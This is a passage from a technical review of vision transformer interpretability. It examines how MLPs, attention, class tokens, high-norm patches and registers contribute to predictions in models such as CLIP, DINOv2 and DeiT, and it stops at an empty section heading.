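where $M^{\ell',h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The attention weights stay at their normal values, so the formula leaves out any effect of the neuron on where later heads attend. It also leaves out routes that pass through a later MLP.

In CLIP ViT-B/32, averaging these contributions did the most damage in layers 8–10 (counting from 0), just before the attention steps with the largest direct effects. Layer 10 is the second-to-last block, which is also where Vilas and colleagues found the strongest class updates from MLPs in other models. In a larger CLIP model, the damage was smaller and spread over more layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, so a neuron that contributes almost nothing on average can still matter for a few images.

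Replacing only the layer 9 neurons' contributions through later attention with their averages reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Accuracy was 52.3% when the neurons' outputs were replaced with their averages and the rest of the network could respond. The second change removes more, but later layers can partly compensate for it. The first result therefore reflects how much this route contributes to the normal output, while the second is a better guide to how much the model depends on layer 9.

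Gandelsman and colleagues also found that single neurons often respond to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The text descriptions that best fit one neuron's contribution included a wooden sled, a wooden cutting board and beach accessories. Several concepts can make such a neuron write in the same direction, and a later step that reads only that direction can't distinguish them. The researchers used such overlaps to generate images that CLIP misclassifies.

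These results combine neurons that act on patches with neurons that act on the class token. They show that MLPs have a large effect on CLIP's output through attention, but not how much of that effect starts with MLP updates to the class token.

### Evidence from other models

Direct contributions are less concentrated in some other models. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, applied the same kind of decomposition to six image encoders. They averaged the direct contributions of one layer after another, starting from the last. ImageNet accuracy quickly dropped to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, all trained on ImageNet, it fell gradually and reached zero only after they had averaged more than half the layers.

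The researchers conclude that models trained on ImageNet store useful features redundantly across layers. DINO was trained without labels but behaved like the models trained with them, which suggests that the training data matters more than the labels. But CLIP and DINOv2 also differ from the others in their training objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. The researchers removed MLPs and attention together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the MLPs' direct contributions are as small in these models as in CLIP.

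In *Pruning by Block Benefit*, Glandorf and Rosenhahn (2025) evaluated the class token and the patches separately in DeiT-S, a small model trained on ImageNet labels, while removing half its parameters. For each attention or MLP step, they trained one small classifier for the class token and another for the patches, then compared each classifier's loss before and after the step.

Attention accounted for almost all the improvement in classification from the class token, while the MLPs' contribution stayed close to zero at every depth. The MLPs improved classification from the patches more than attention did, but both contributions shrank with depth, and the last two MLPs added almost nothing. Glandorf and Rosenhahn report similar results for other models and datasets.

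They suggest that MLPs add little to the class token because it is only one of 197 tokens that share the same weights. This can't explain why the final MLP also added almost nothing to it, because that MLP's updates to the patches don't affect the prediction, so the classification loss trains it only through the class token. Another possibility is that late MLPs mainly change the form of the class information. If a trained classifier can already separate the classes before the MLP, moving the same information into the directions that the model's own classifier uses may not lower the trained classifier's loss any further.

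*First Attentions Last* tested how closely an MLP depends on the attention step in its own block by removing the connection from attention to the MLP in every block of a ViT-B, while still adding the attention updates to the stream. Accuracy fell much less than when attention was removed altogether, though the difference was smaller in smaller models. The MLPs' inputs also stayed similar from block to block, even when the attention outputs changed a lot. Much of an MLP's input must therefore have entered the stream in earlier blocks.

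Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, found that MLPs affect which attention heads matter. They ranked 384 heads in V-JEPA, a video transformer, by how much accuracy fell when they disabled random groups of heads. The change a head caused, measured immediately after attention, had almost no correlation with its rank (−0.05, where negative means larger changes go with more important heads). Measured after the MLP in the same block, the correlation was −0.21. Setting that MLP's output to zero also changed the ranking of some heads considerably.

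The correlation is weak even after the MLP, so this measure explains little of a head's importance. Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a retraining experiment. They kept only the less important half of the heads and retrained only the MLPs, which recovered part of the lost performance. The remaining heads' outputs contained useful information that the original MLPs had not made easy to use. The study examined the model's representations in general, not a class token.

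### Why the measures disagree

The apparent conflict looks different once we separate the measures and the tokens.

| Measure | Model | Tokens | Larger contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | ViT-B/32 | Class token | MLPs, after the first few layers |
| Image-specific direct effect on the output | CLIP | Class token | Attention in the last four blocks |
| Best match between write vectors and classes | Most of the seven ViTs | Weights shared by all tokens | MLPs in late blocks |
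| Improvement in a newly trained classifier | DeiT-S | Class token | Attention |
| Improvement in a newly trained classifier | DeiT-S | Patches | MLPs |

The length of an update, like the norm ratios that Raghu and colleagues measured, includes content that is the same for every image. Averaging over images leaves this content unchanged, so it has no effect on accuracy in the CLIP experiment. Gandelsman and colleagues report that the direct contributions of CLIP's MLPs are close to constant across images. MLPs can therefore write the longest vectors while attention supplies nearly all the content that distinguishes images at the output.

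Large MLP updates can also depend on attention. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that in CLIP ViT-L/14, the MLPs in layers 11 and 12 contribute most to making a few tokens extremely large, while attention in layers 9 and 10 determines which candidate tokens become large. Without attention in layers 9–12, some tokens became large that normally would not.

Direct effect and class alignment also differ when an MLP writes a class direction into a patch in block 11 and attention carries it to the class token in block 12. This counts as the MLP's contribution under class alignment and as attention's under direct effect, though the output needs both. Such paths are probably the best explanation of why MLPs have strong class directions and a large effect through later attention, but a small direct effect on CLIP's output.

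Vilas and colleagues found the strongest class updates in the penultimate MLPs, while Glandorf and Rosenhahn found almost no improvement there, even in the patches. The results may differ because late MLPs align patches with the final classifier after the classes are already separable by a newly trained one. But the models also differ, and DeiT-S was being pruned during the measurements. Applying both measures to the same unpruned model would distinguish between these explanations.

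The small direct effect of MLPs in CLIP may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers. CLIP learns to match images with text, while the classifiers that Vilas and colleagues studied learn a fixed set of class directions that MLP neurons can write directly. Averaging only the MLP updates to the class token in one of those classifiers would test this, but none of these studies did that.

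## How class-token information leaks into patches and returns

Attention also carries information from the class token to the patches, and attention in a later block can carry it back. A signal can therefore survive in the patches after later updates erase it from the class token, then return before the classifier reads that token. This exchange can also fill a patch with information about the whole image and displace information about the patch's own location.

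Let $\alpha_{i0}$ be the attention that patch $i$ gives the class token, and $\alpha_{0i}$ the attention that the class token gives patch $i$. Take a single head per block, and leave out LayerNorm and the MLPs. The content that goes out in block $\ell$ and comes straight back in block $\ell+1$ then adds the following to the class token:

$$\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha^{\ell+1}_{0i}\,\alpha^{\ell}_{i0}\Big)\, M^{\ell+1} M^{\ell}\, c$$

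The bracket multiplies two attention weights, so a few patches can contribute more than all the others. If every patch gives the class token 5% of its attention and the class token gives 90% of its attention to patches, the bracket is 0.045. A single patch that gives the class token 40% of its attention and receives 30% of the class token's attention contributes 0.12. The matrices $M$ determine whether the returning content strengthens the original signal, cancels it or points in another direction.

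### Does the class token relay information between patches?

In *FlowCut*, Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that the class token gathers information from the whole image and broadcasts it to the patches. For each token in the vision encoders of models such as LLaVA-1.5, they recorded which token it attended to most and which attended to it most. In early layers, patches attended mainly to their neighbours and the class token, while the class token attended broadly. In deeper layers, the patches and the class token converged on the same few patches, which were often far away. The researchers reasoned that patches had little direct access to distant parts of the image early on, so the class token must have supplied information about them.

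Attention patterns alone can't establish that the class token is a relay. If a patch gives 10% of its attention to the class token and 0.4% to each of 200 distant patches, the class token is its largest single source, but the distant patches together have eight times the weight. Information can also spread from neighbour to neighbour over several layers. Tong and colleagues found that some tokens with high attention had small value vectors, so a large weight doesn't always mean a large transfer. Their method for discarding image tokens, which relies partly on class-token attention, kept 96.0% of LLaVA-1.5's average performance with 64 of its 576 image tokens, but class-token attention could help to pick out useful patches even if the class token isn't a relay.

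Vilas and colleagues tested the connection in ViT-B/32 by setting attention weights to zero. They applied class projection to every patch token in the last block and counted how often the correct class ranked first. In the intact model, the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of patches. This fell to 0.12% when patches could not attend to other patches, close to the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes, but did not change when patches could not attend to the class token. Patches in this model therefore don't need the class token to develop class content.

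The drop to 0.12% is harder to interpret. The class token and the patches could still attend to each other, so the class token might have relayed some class information to the patches. But the network had never been trained under these conditions, and the class token may have had little to relay because the patches it drew from had lost nearly all their context.

The unchanged 60.73% is also an average over all patches, so a large effect on one patch in fifty could go unnoticed. It measures only class content in the form that the output classifier uses. The result is strong evidence against a relay that most patches depend on, but not against an exchange that greatly changes a few of them.

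Vilas and colleagues also deleted the object's patches from the input. The share of background patches that identified the correct class fell from 56.24% to 38.68%. Some of the class information in the background therefore came from the object, but much of it came from the surroundings, which often predict the class by themselves.

### High-norm patches and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found a small group of patches with an unusual amount of global content while investigating why DINOv2 did poorly at unsupervised object discovery, which its predecessor DINO had done well. In the giant DINOv2, most patch tokens had a norm, or length, below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. The norms of these patches diverged from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three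 largest had such patches. They mostly occurred in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds, where a patch repeats what its neighbours contain.

High-norm patches had lost much of their local content. A linear probe identified the position of an ordinary patch 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a high-norm patch, and reconstructed the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately. High-norm patches held more global content than ordinary ones. A classifier that received one high-norm patch per image recognised aircraft models with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch and 87.3% from the class token. On ImageNet the gap between patch types was much smaller, with 69.0% accuracy from a high-norm patch and 65.8% from an ordinary one.

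Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse redundant patches as storage, and introduced register tokens to serve as storage instead. Registers start as learned vectors, and the output does not use them. Models trained with registers no longer had high-norm patches. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, but the researchers used four. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its object discovery score on the VOC 2007 dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the object discovery score fell from 38.8% to 37.1% even though the high-norm patches were gone. Some later designs include registers as standard, such as *ViT-5* (2026), which uses four in every model.

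Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated many of these experiments on a wider range of models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They confirmed the results for the giant DINOv2 but also found high-norm patches in models with far fewer than 300 million parameters. The base-size OpenCLIP had at least as many of these patches as the huge one. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of classifiers that received a single token per image. In the table, "high-norm" means the 2% of patches with the largest norms in each model, including DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers. Swin and PVT have no class token, so the first column uses the average of their patches.

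| Model | Class token or patch average | High-norm patch | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 81.6 | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| DeiT-III-M | 81.1 | 79.0 | 69.2 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8 | 69.5 | 59.2 |
| DINOv2-S | 74.8 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Swin-S | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| PVTv2-b2 | 80.9 | 63.5 | 69.3 |

Swin and PVT develop high-norm patches without a class token, so leakage from a class token can't be the only cause. In PVT, high-norm patches were also worse for classification than ordinary ones, so a high norm is not a reliable sign of global content.

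Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches in DINOv2-L that dominated the class token's attention map without having unusually high norms. This may be because they measured at the output of the last block, and Ma and colleagues report that patch norms drop sharply in that block. One block earlier, the patches that attract the most attention have norms about ten times those of ordinary patches.

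The global content in registers seems to overlap with the class token's. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on different combinations of tokens from DINOv2 with registers. Adding the registers to the class token and the patch average changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Replacing the class token with the registers lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in the small model, 1.6 in the base model and almost nothing in the large one. These comparisons all included the patch average, so some of the overlap may be with the patches.

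Later blocks can depend heavily on the tokens that hold this content. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) deleted about 90% of the patches partway through several models and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. In DINOv3, with a classifier that read only the average of the remaining patches, 49.4% of predictions stayed the same after deletion at block 6. Deleting the class token and registers as well reduced this to 3.9%. SigLIP 2 has neither a class token nor registers and forms high-norm patches instead. Always keeping its five highest-norm patches raised the share of unchanged predictions from 8.7% to 36.6%, compared with 11.7% for keeping five random patches.

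These results show that patches in the later blocks of DINOv3 still depend on the class token, the registers or both. They more likely depend on the registers, which have most of the high norms. The test can't separate the loss of content from the disruption of attention, because deleting a token that receives much of the attention forces every head to redistribute its weights.

### How high-norm patches form

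In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to a few MLP neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norms jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and the class token's attention to the affected patches rose immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at these patches. The researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. Both the high norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch.

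They also moved the activations to an extra token initialized to zeros, which they call a test-time register. In DINOv2-L, this token held as much global content as the original high-norm patches. A classifier trained on it reached 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a central patch and 85.6% for the class token. Setting the neurons to zero without moving their activations lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. The researchers conclude that the model needs the effect of these outliers, which can come from either a high-norm token or a bias added to attention. The experiments are strong causal evidence about what produces the high norms, but don't show why the neurons respond to some patches and not others.

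Ma and colleagues propose an earlier cause, that some patches take in too much from the class token. Their theoretical argument uses a network with attention and shortcuts but no LayerNorm, MLPs or learned projections. Values pass through attention unchanged, so a patch $p_i$ among $N$ patches changes as follows:

$$p_i^{\ell+1} = p_i^{\ell} + \alpha_{i0}^{\ell}\, c^{\ell} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell}\, p_j^{\ell}$$

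The attention weights are non-negative and sum to one. Two further assumptions do most of the work. The class token's own attention returns a copy of the class token, so $c^{\ell+1} = 2c^{\ell}$ and its direction never changes. Every patch also gives the class token at least a fraction $\varepsilon > 0$ of its attention in every layer. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest distance between any patch and the class token, divided by the length of the class token:

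$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\max_i \lVert p_i^\ell - c^\ell \rVert}{\lVert c^\ell \rVert}, \qquad \rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell$$

The bound comes from tracking the difference $e_i = p_i - c$ between each patch and the class token. Substituting this into the update gives $e_i^{\ell+1} = e_i^\ell + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^\ell e_j^\ell$. The weights in the sum add up to at most $1-\varepsilon$, so the largest difference grows by a factor of at most $2-\varepsilon$ per layer. The class token grows by a factor of exactly 2, so the size of the largest difference relative to the class token is multiplied by at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$ per layer. Over many layers, every patch ends up pointing in the same direction as the class token.

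The speed depends strongly on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, ten layers reduce the bound to 11% of its starting value. If attention were uniform over 257 tokens, $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.004, and 24 layers would reduce the bound only to 95% of its starting value. The argument therefore matters mainly for patches that attend heavily to the class token.

The simplified class token receives nothing from the patches, so the bound describes the leak but not the return. The bound also predicts that all patches drift towards the class token, whereas only a few become unusual in trained models. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it explains neither this selectivity nor the sharp rise in norms. The proof would also apply to any other token, such as a register, that kept its direction and received steady attention.

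### Limiting how much patches read

Ma and colleagues use the term "rogue patches" for the few background patches that end up receiving more attention from the class token than any object patch does. They tracked these patches through the 24 blocks of a trained DINOv2-L. The patches began to attend unusually strongly to the class token around blocks 13–15, peaking at 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around block 17, and the class token's attention to them rose around blocks 18–20. The order was the same in DINOv2-g and OpenCLIP ViT-L/14.

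An early event need not cause a later one, so the researchers intervened. They capped each patch's attention to the class token at a value $\Omega$ in every block and shared the excess among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights:

$$\tilde\alpha_{i0} = \min(\alpha_{i0}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{1 - \min(\alpha_{i0}, \Omega)}{1 - \alpha_{i0}} \quad (j \neq 0)$$

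The class token's own attention weights were not directly altered, so they could change only in response to changes in the tokens. In DINOv2-L, the average norm of rogue patches was 523 without a cap. It fell to 354, 289 and 173 with caps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and to 124 when patches couldn't attend to the class token at all. The table compares having no cap with fully blocking patches' attention to the class token in three models.

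| Model | Norm of rogue patches, no cap | Norm, fully blocked | Class-token attention to them, no cap | Attention, fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 523 | 124 | 0.286 | 0.115 |
| DINOv2-g | 478 | 53 | 0.093 | 0.004 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 109 | 89 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |

The steady response to the cap is good evidence that reading the class token contributes to the high norms in DINOv2. How much it contributes depends on the model. In DINOv2-g, blocking it lowered the norm of rogue patches almost to 50, the norm of ordinary background patches. In DINOv2-L, their norm remained about two and a half times that of ordinary patches, and in OpenCLIP they kept 82% of their norm.

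This difference helps reconcile the two accounts. Jiang and colleagues mainly analyzed OpenCLIP, where the neurons evidently produce high norms with little contribution from the class token. In DINOv2, content read from the class token may activate similar neurons. Recording those neurons while blocking reads from the class token would test this.

The experiment measured norms and attention, but not what the rogue patches contained. Much of the class token can be the same for every image, so the patches may have been receiving a constant that activates the neurons, and may have gathered their global content from other patches afterwards. Blocking attention to the class token also gives every patch more input from the other patches, so capping attention to another heavily attended token would help show how much of the effect is specific to the class token.

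### Three repairs for trained models

Ma and colleagues turned the intervention into three ways to repair a trained model. All three stop patches from attending to the class token when the model runs. The simplest, masking, does only this and leaves the weights unchanged.

The second, value surgery, also changes what patches pass on through attention. Using 500 ImageNet images, the researchers looked for columns of each head's value matrix that consistently made large contributions to the class token's value vector. They scaled the selected columns to length 1, collected them in a matrix $D$, and changed the value vector $z$ of every patch to

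$$\tilde z = z - \kappa\, D\,[D^\top z]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative entries with zero and $\kappa$ sets the strength. With one direction, a positive component $s$ becomes $(1-\kappa)s$, so $\kappa = 1$ would remove it exactly. The researchers used 2.0 for DINOv2-L, 3.8 for DINOv2-g and 7.0 for OpenCLIP. In OpenCLIP, where they selected at most one direction per head, this turns a component of $s$ into $-6s$. The surgery therefore writes strongly in the opposite direction, which may help to cancel content that earlier layers have already put into the patches.

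The third repair is to fine-tune the whole model. The researchers trained DINOv2-L for 1,000 steps, keeping the class token close to its original value and penalising attention patterns in which a few patches attend to the class token far more than the other patches do. For OpenCLIP, they combined a similar penalty with the usual image–text training on about two million pairs.

The table compares the repairs with registers. The first two columns give the percentage of VOC 2007 images in which an unsupervised method located an object. The next two give the overlap between the true object and a mask made from the class token's attention. The last column gives the overlap when OpenCLIP labels the pixels of VOC 2012 images by comparing patches with class names.

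| Method | Objects found, DINOv2-L | Objects found, DINOv2-g | Attention mask, DINOv2-L | Attention mask, DINOv2-g | Pixel labels, OpenCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 47.4 | 33.4 |
| Trained registers | 65.6 | 64.8 | 52.0 | 61.4 | – |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 35.1 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 40.5 |
| Value surgery | 66.3 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 43.0 |
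| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | – | 64.8 | – | 45.1 |

Masking improved every score, and the other two repairs usually improved the scores further. For object discovery, the researchers chose each method's best settings on the test data, so differences of a point or less mean little.

In OpenCLIP, masking barely reduced the high norms but improved pixel labelling by 7 points, while a test-time register, which moves the high norms out of the patches, improved it by less than 2 points. In this model, letting patches attend to the class token apparently harms their local content, whether or not they have high norms.

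All these tasks depend on local features or attention maps. They don't measure whether the class token becomes better or worse for classification when patches can't read it, so they can't establish whether passing its information into the patches and back helps the model.

### Lazy aggregation

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* attributes this leakage to training. Image-level labels don't specify which patches contain the object, and global attention lets any patch absorb information from any other. Background patches are plentiful, so the easiest way to lower the loss may be to spread information about the object into them and collect it from there. The paper calls this lazy aggregation.

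The researchers measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box. The figure was 42.7% for a ViT trained on labels and 68.4% for a ResNet. Registers removed the ViT's high norms but left the figure at 41.5%. In OpenCLIP, registers lowered it from 39.8% to 37.6%. DINO has no high-norm patches, but its figure was only 45.3%. High norms therefore can't explain why the class token resembles the background. The figure was also already low at the start of training, while Darcet and colleagues saw high norms only after a third of training.

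The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Larger patches raised the score from 44% to 52%, but they also reduced the proportion of background patches by about 10%, so even a randomly chosen patch would have landed on the object more often. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-S raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8%, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%, and a less accurate model may spread less class information overall.

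The paper's remedy, LazyStrike, changes how the model builds its summary during training. A filter smooths each patch vector across its dimensions. For each of the token's dimensions, LazyStrike then averages the patches whose values changed least under smoothing. The score rose from 42.7% to 55.1% in the model trained on labels and from 44.5% to 69.7% in DINO, and the high norms disappeared. In a CLIP-style model, averaging half the patches this way also raised ImageNet accuracy from 55.8% to 56.2%.

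LazyStrike's success fits both lazy aggregation and leakage from the class token. The method replaces the class token's output with an average of patches, so the class token is no longer trained to collect a summary that could leak. The two explanations are also compatible, since lazy aggregation describes why training might favour global content in the background and Ma and colleagues describe one way it gets there. The blocking test in ViT-B/32 suggests that direct attention between patches is the main route in a model trained on labels. In DINOv2, the class token matters more, at least for the patches that develop high norms.

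Training a model from scratch with the class-token route blocked would show whether the background bias still develops. Ma and colleagues leave that experiment to future work, though some architectures already block this route for other reasons.

### Class-token centrality and mixing in three model sizes

Patches may also attend to the class token at different depths in different models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured this in ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 on ImageNet. The method averages attention over heads and treats each layer as a random walk, where a walker moves from token $i$ to token $j$ with probability $\alpha_{ij}$. Class-token centrality is the fraction of time the walker would spend on the class token in the long run. It is high when other tokens attend strongly to the class token.

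A second measure, the information scrambling index, tests how far the content of each patch has spread to other patches. One linear decoder tries to reconstruct a patch's initial embedding from that patch's token alone. Another can also combine tokens from all positions, using one learned mixing matrix for every image. Each decoder's error (MSE) gives a score that is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always outputs zeros:

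$$\mathrm{InfoX} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{perfect}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{zeros}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

$$\text{Scrambling index} = \mathrm{InfoX}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{InfoX}_{\text{self}}$$

A positive index means other patches help with the reconstruction. The table also includes NC2, which measures how far the class averages are from being evenly spaced (lower is better). The paper reports two different sets of final NC2 values.

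| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality, first → last layer | 0.458 → 0.018 | 0.502 → 0.004 | 0.373 → 0.010 |
| Scrambling index, first / lowest / last | 0.020 / −0.001 / −0.001 | 0.026 / 0.004 / 0.009 | 0.022 / 0.006 / 0.031 |
| Final class-token probe accuracy | 78.8% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| NC2, first set | 3.420 | 1.679 | 4.173 |
| NC2, second set | 0.564 | 0.486 | 0.541 |

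Krishna Kumar interprets the fall in centrality as the network bypassing its class token in favour of agreement among patches. But centrality depends on how much tokens attend to the class token, not on how much information that token gathers or the classifier uses. Between the fifth and last blocks of ViT-B, centrality fell from 0.305 to 0.004 while the accuracy of a probe on the class token rose from 26% to 84%, so the class token became more informative as patches attended to it less.

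This timing may explain the result Vilas and colleagues found in a similar model. If patches read the class token mainly before it holds much class information, blocking the connection should have little effect on their class content. Rogue patches in DINOv2-L read it most in the second half of the network, when it may hold more of that information. But centrality describes all tokens together, so it could miss a few patches that keep reading the class token.

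Krishna Kumar describes ViT-B's low, stable scrambling index as controlled mixing and ViT-L's rising index as excessive mixing that wastes depth. But ViT-L had the highest probe accuracy of the three models, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 86% between layers 18 and 23 while its index rose from 0.019 to 0.031. The slightly negative values in ViT-S are also poor evidence of harmful mixing. The decoder that sees all patches could match the single-patch decoder by ignoring the other patches, so a worse score reflects how well it trained or generalised.

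The paper links lower centrality to better geometry because ViT-B has both the lowest centrality and the lowest NC2. Two unrelated measures would rank three models in the same order one time in six. The centrality ranking matches the second set of NC2 values but not the first, in which ViT-S and ViT-L swap places. The paper also reports a rank correlation of about 0.89. Three models without ties can't produce that value, so the correlation must include other data points, such as layers. Measures that change steadily with depth can correlate strongly across layers without affecting each other.

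The three models differ in width and number of heads, and ViT-L also differs in depth. Any of these differences could change both centrality and geometry, or better geometry could lead patches to attend less to the class token. Krishna Kumar acknowledges that the claims are correlational. Testing them would require training several copies of one model that differ only in how strongly patches can attend to the class token.

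## What can be read from the token and what the model uses

A signal can be present in the class token without affecting the model's answer. Linear probes test whether a newly trained classifier can read the signal, and class projection tests whether the model's own classifier can. Activation patching and token shuffling test whether the model uses the signal.

### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose a model decides whether an image shows a cat or a dog. Its class token has two entries, $(x, y)$, and its classifier answers "cat" if the final $y$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Halfway through the network, the class token is $(1, 0)$ for cats and $(-1, 0)$ for dogs. One patch holds a copy of $x$, called $p$, which is also $1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs.

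At this point, a new probe that reads $x$ always predicts the class correctly. Class projection shows no class information, because the model's own classifier reads only $y$, which is still 0. Whether the model uses $x$ depends on how later blocks compute $y$. The table gives the final $y$ for an image of a cat in three possible models, before and after we replace its class token with one from an image of a dog.

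| How later blocks compute $y$ | Normal run | With a dog's class token |
|---|---|---|
| $y = x$ | 1 | −1 |
| $y = p$ | 1 | 1 |
| $y = x + 2p$ | 3 | 1 |

Only the model with $y = x$ changes its answer. The model with $y = p$ doesn't use the class token's content. The model with $y = x + 2p$ does use it, so the score falls from 3 to 1, but the patch has more weight and the answer stays the same. An experiment that only counts correct answers can't distinguish the last two models.

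Changing a token can also change the answer even when no probe can read the answer from that token. For example, if the answer depends on whether two patches have the same sign, neither patch reveals the answer by itself, but flipping the sign of either one changes the answer.

### A model that counts objects

Huang and Chang found both kinds of mismatch in one model. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on an empty background, using 100 images for each count from 1 to 10. The shapes were squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three, so every patch was either completely black or empty. The fine-tuned model counted correctly in all training and test images.

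The main example uses an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. Six experiments copied part of the model's state from its run on one image into its run on the other, one layer at a time, and measured the difference between the scores for "2" and "1".

| State copied | Source image | Target image | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of object B | Two objects | One object | Early |
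| Empty patches where B had been | One object | Two objects | Early |
| Patches of object A | Two objects | One object | Middle |
| Patches of object A | One object | Two objects | Middle |
| Class token | Two objects | One object | Final |
| Class token | One object | Two objects | Final |

Whenever the answer changed, it changed to the count in the source image. The results for object A are surprising because A appears in both images, so copying its patches neither adds nor removes an object. By the middle layers, A's patches must carry information that depends on the rest of the image.

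Huang and Chang then trained probes to read the count from the class token, from a random object patch and from a random background patch. All the probes did poorly in the early layers. In the middle layers, accuracy on the class token rose sharply to above 90%, but copying the token there did not change the answer. Copying object patches in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes couldn't read the count from them accurately. Probes on object patches passed 90% only in the final layers, where copying the patches had no effect.

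The architecture explains part of the result for late object patches, because a patch can't influence the class token after the last attention step. The architecture doesn't explain the lack of effect in the layers just before that step, or the result for the class token, whose shortcut leads to the classifier.

Huang and Chang tested 20 image pairs and report the same general pattern. With more objects, copying middle-layer patches moved the answer toward the full count but did not reliably restore it. In one pair, the full image had four objects and the altered one had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's patches raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6–8 (counting from 0), but not at layers 9–11. Copying one square as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7. Copying the rectangle and two squares never restored the answer to 4.

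They suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still writing count information from the patches into the class token, so later updates override the information in a copied token. By the final layers this writing has stopped, and the token determines the answer. They call this account preliminary. Blocking the class token's attention to the patches after copying the token would test it directly. The evidence comes from one model on a very simple task, in which the shapes line up exactly with the patches.

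### Shuffling class tokens in five pretrained models

*Lab Note* reports a similar mismatch for ordinary photographs in five base-size models: a ViT trained on labels, DeiT (trained partly to imitate a convolutional network), BEiT (trained to reconstruct hidden patches and then on labels), DINOv2 and CLIP. In all five, probes recovered the ImageNet label from the class token more accurately at deeper layers. Shuffling the class tokens between images affected the model's accuracy only when done in the last layers. The note concludes that later layers never use the label information in early class tokens. These are one researcher's informal results, so they are best treated as preliminary.

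The five models also make their predictions differently. The ViT and BEiT classifiers can use the class token alone. DeiT averages the class token's output with that of an extra distillation token, and DINOv2's classifier uses the class token together with the average of the patches. These other sources could hide the effect of a shuffle, so the researcher switched them off where possible. Shuffling at the last layer then reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that shuffling removes the information as intended. Without its distillation token, DeiT lost accuracy only when the shuffle was in the later layers.

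The classifier in this test used only the average of CLIP's patches, so shuffling the class tokens had little effect at any layer. This suggests that the patch average hardly depends on which image's class token the patches attend to. But the test can't establish whether CLIP uses its early class tokens, because CLIP's own image embedding comes from the final class token, as Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*. In the lab note's data, a probe on that final token was more accurate than the patch average. A proper test would repeat the shuffling and classify images with CLIP's own embedding.

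The same researcher measured how quickly label information returns after a shuffle, using the ViT and small images from 200 classes. The accuracy of probes trained on normal class tokens fell almost to chance at the shuffled layer. In the last layers, a shuffle one layer earlier barely lowered accuracy, so a single block could restore most of the label information. In the middle layers, accuracy took longer to recover. A shuffled token carries the label of another image, so the wrong label may have survived there, or the blocks may have been slow to write the right one. In either case, the middle layers build on what the token already holds more than the last layers do.

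Another experiment tested whether a class token needs any information about the image before it reaches a late layer. For each of the last four layers of DINOv2, the researcher replaced the image's class token with a random token from a distribution learned for this purpose. A small classifier then read the token after that one layer. Random tokens gave much better accuracy than the image's own token in the first two layers tested, but the image's own token did as well or better in the last two. Keeping the image's own token next to the random one did not improve the results.

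The patches in these layers must therefore hold label information that a token can collect in one step. But the comparison favours the random tokens, because the researcher trained their distribution for this task, while DINOv2's training never required labels to be readable from its intermediate class tokens. The patches also came from a normal run, so some of this information could have come from the class token in earlier layers. The researcher had not tuned the training, and the choice of starting weights improved the results for the earlier layers and worsened them for the last one.

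### Unused or replaceable?

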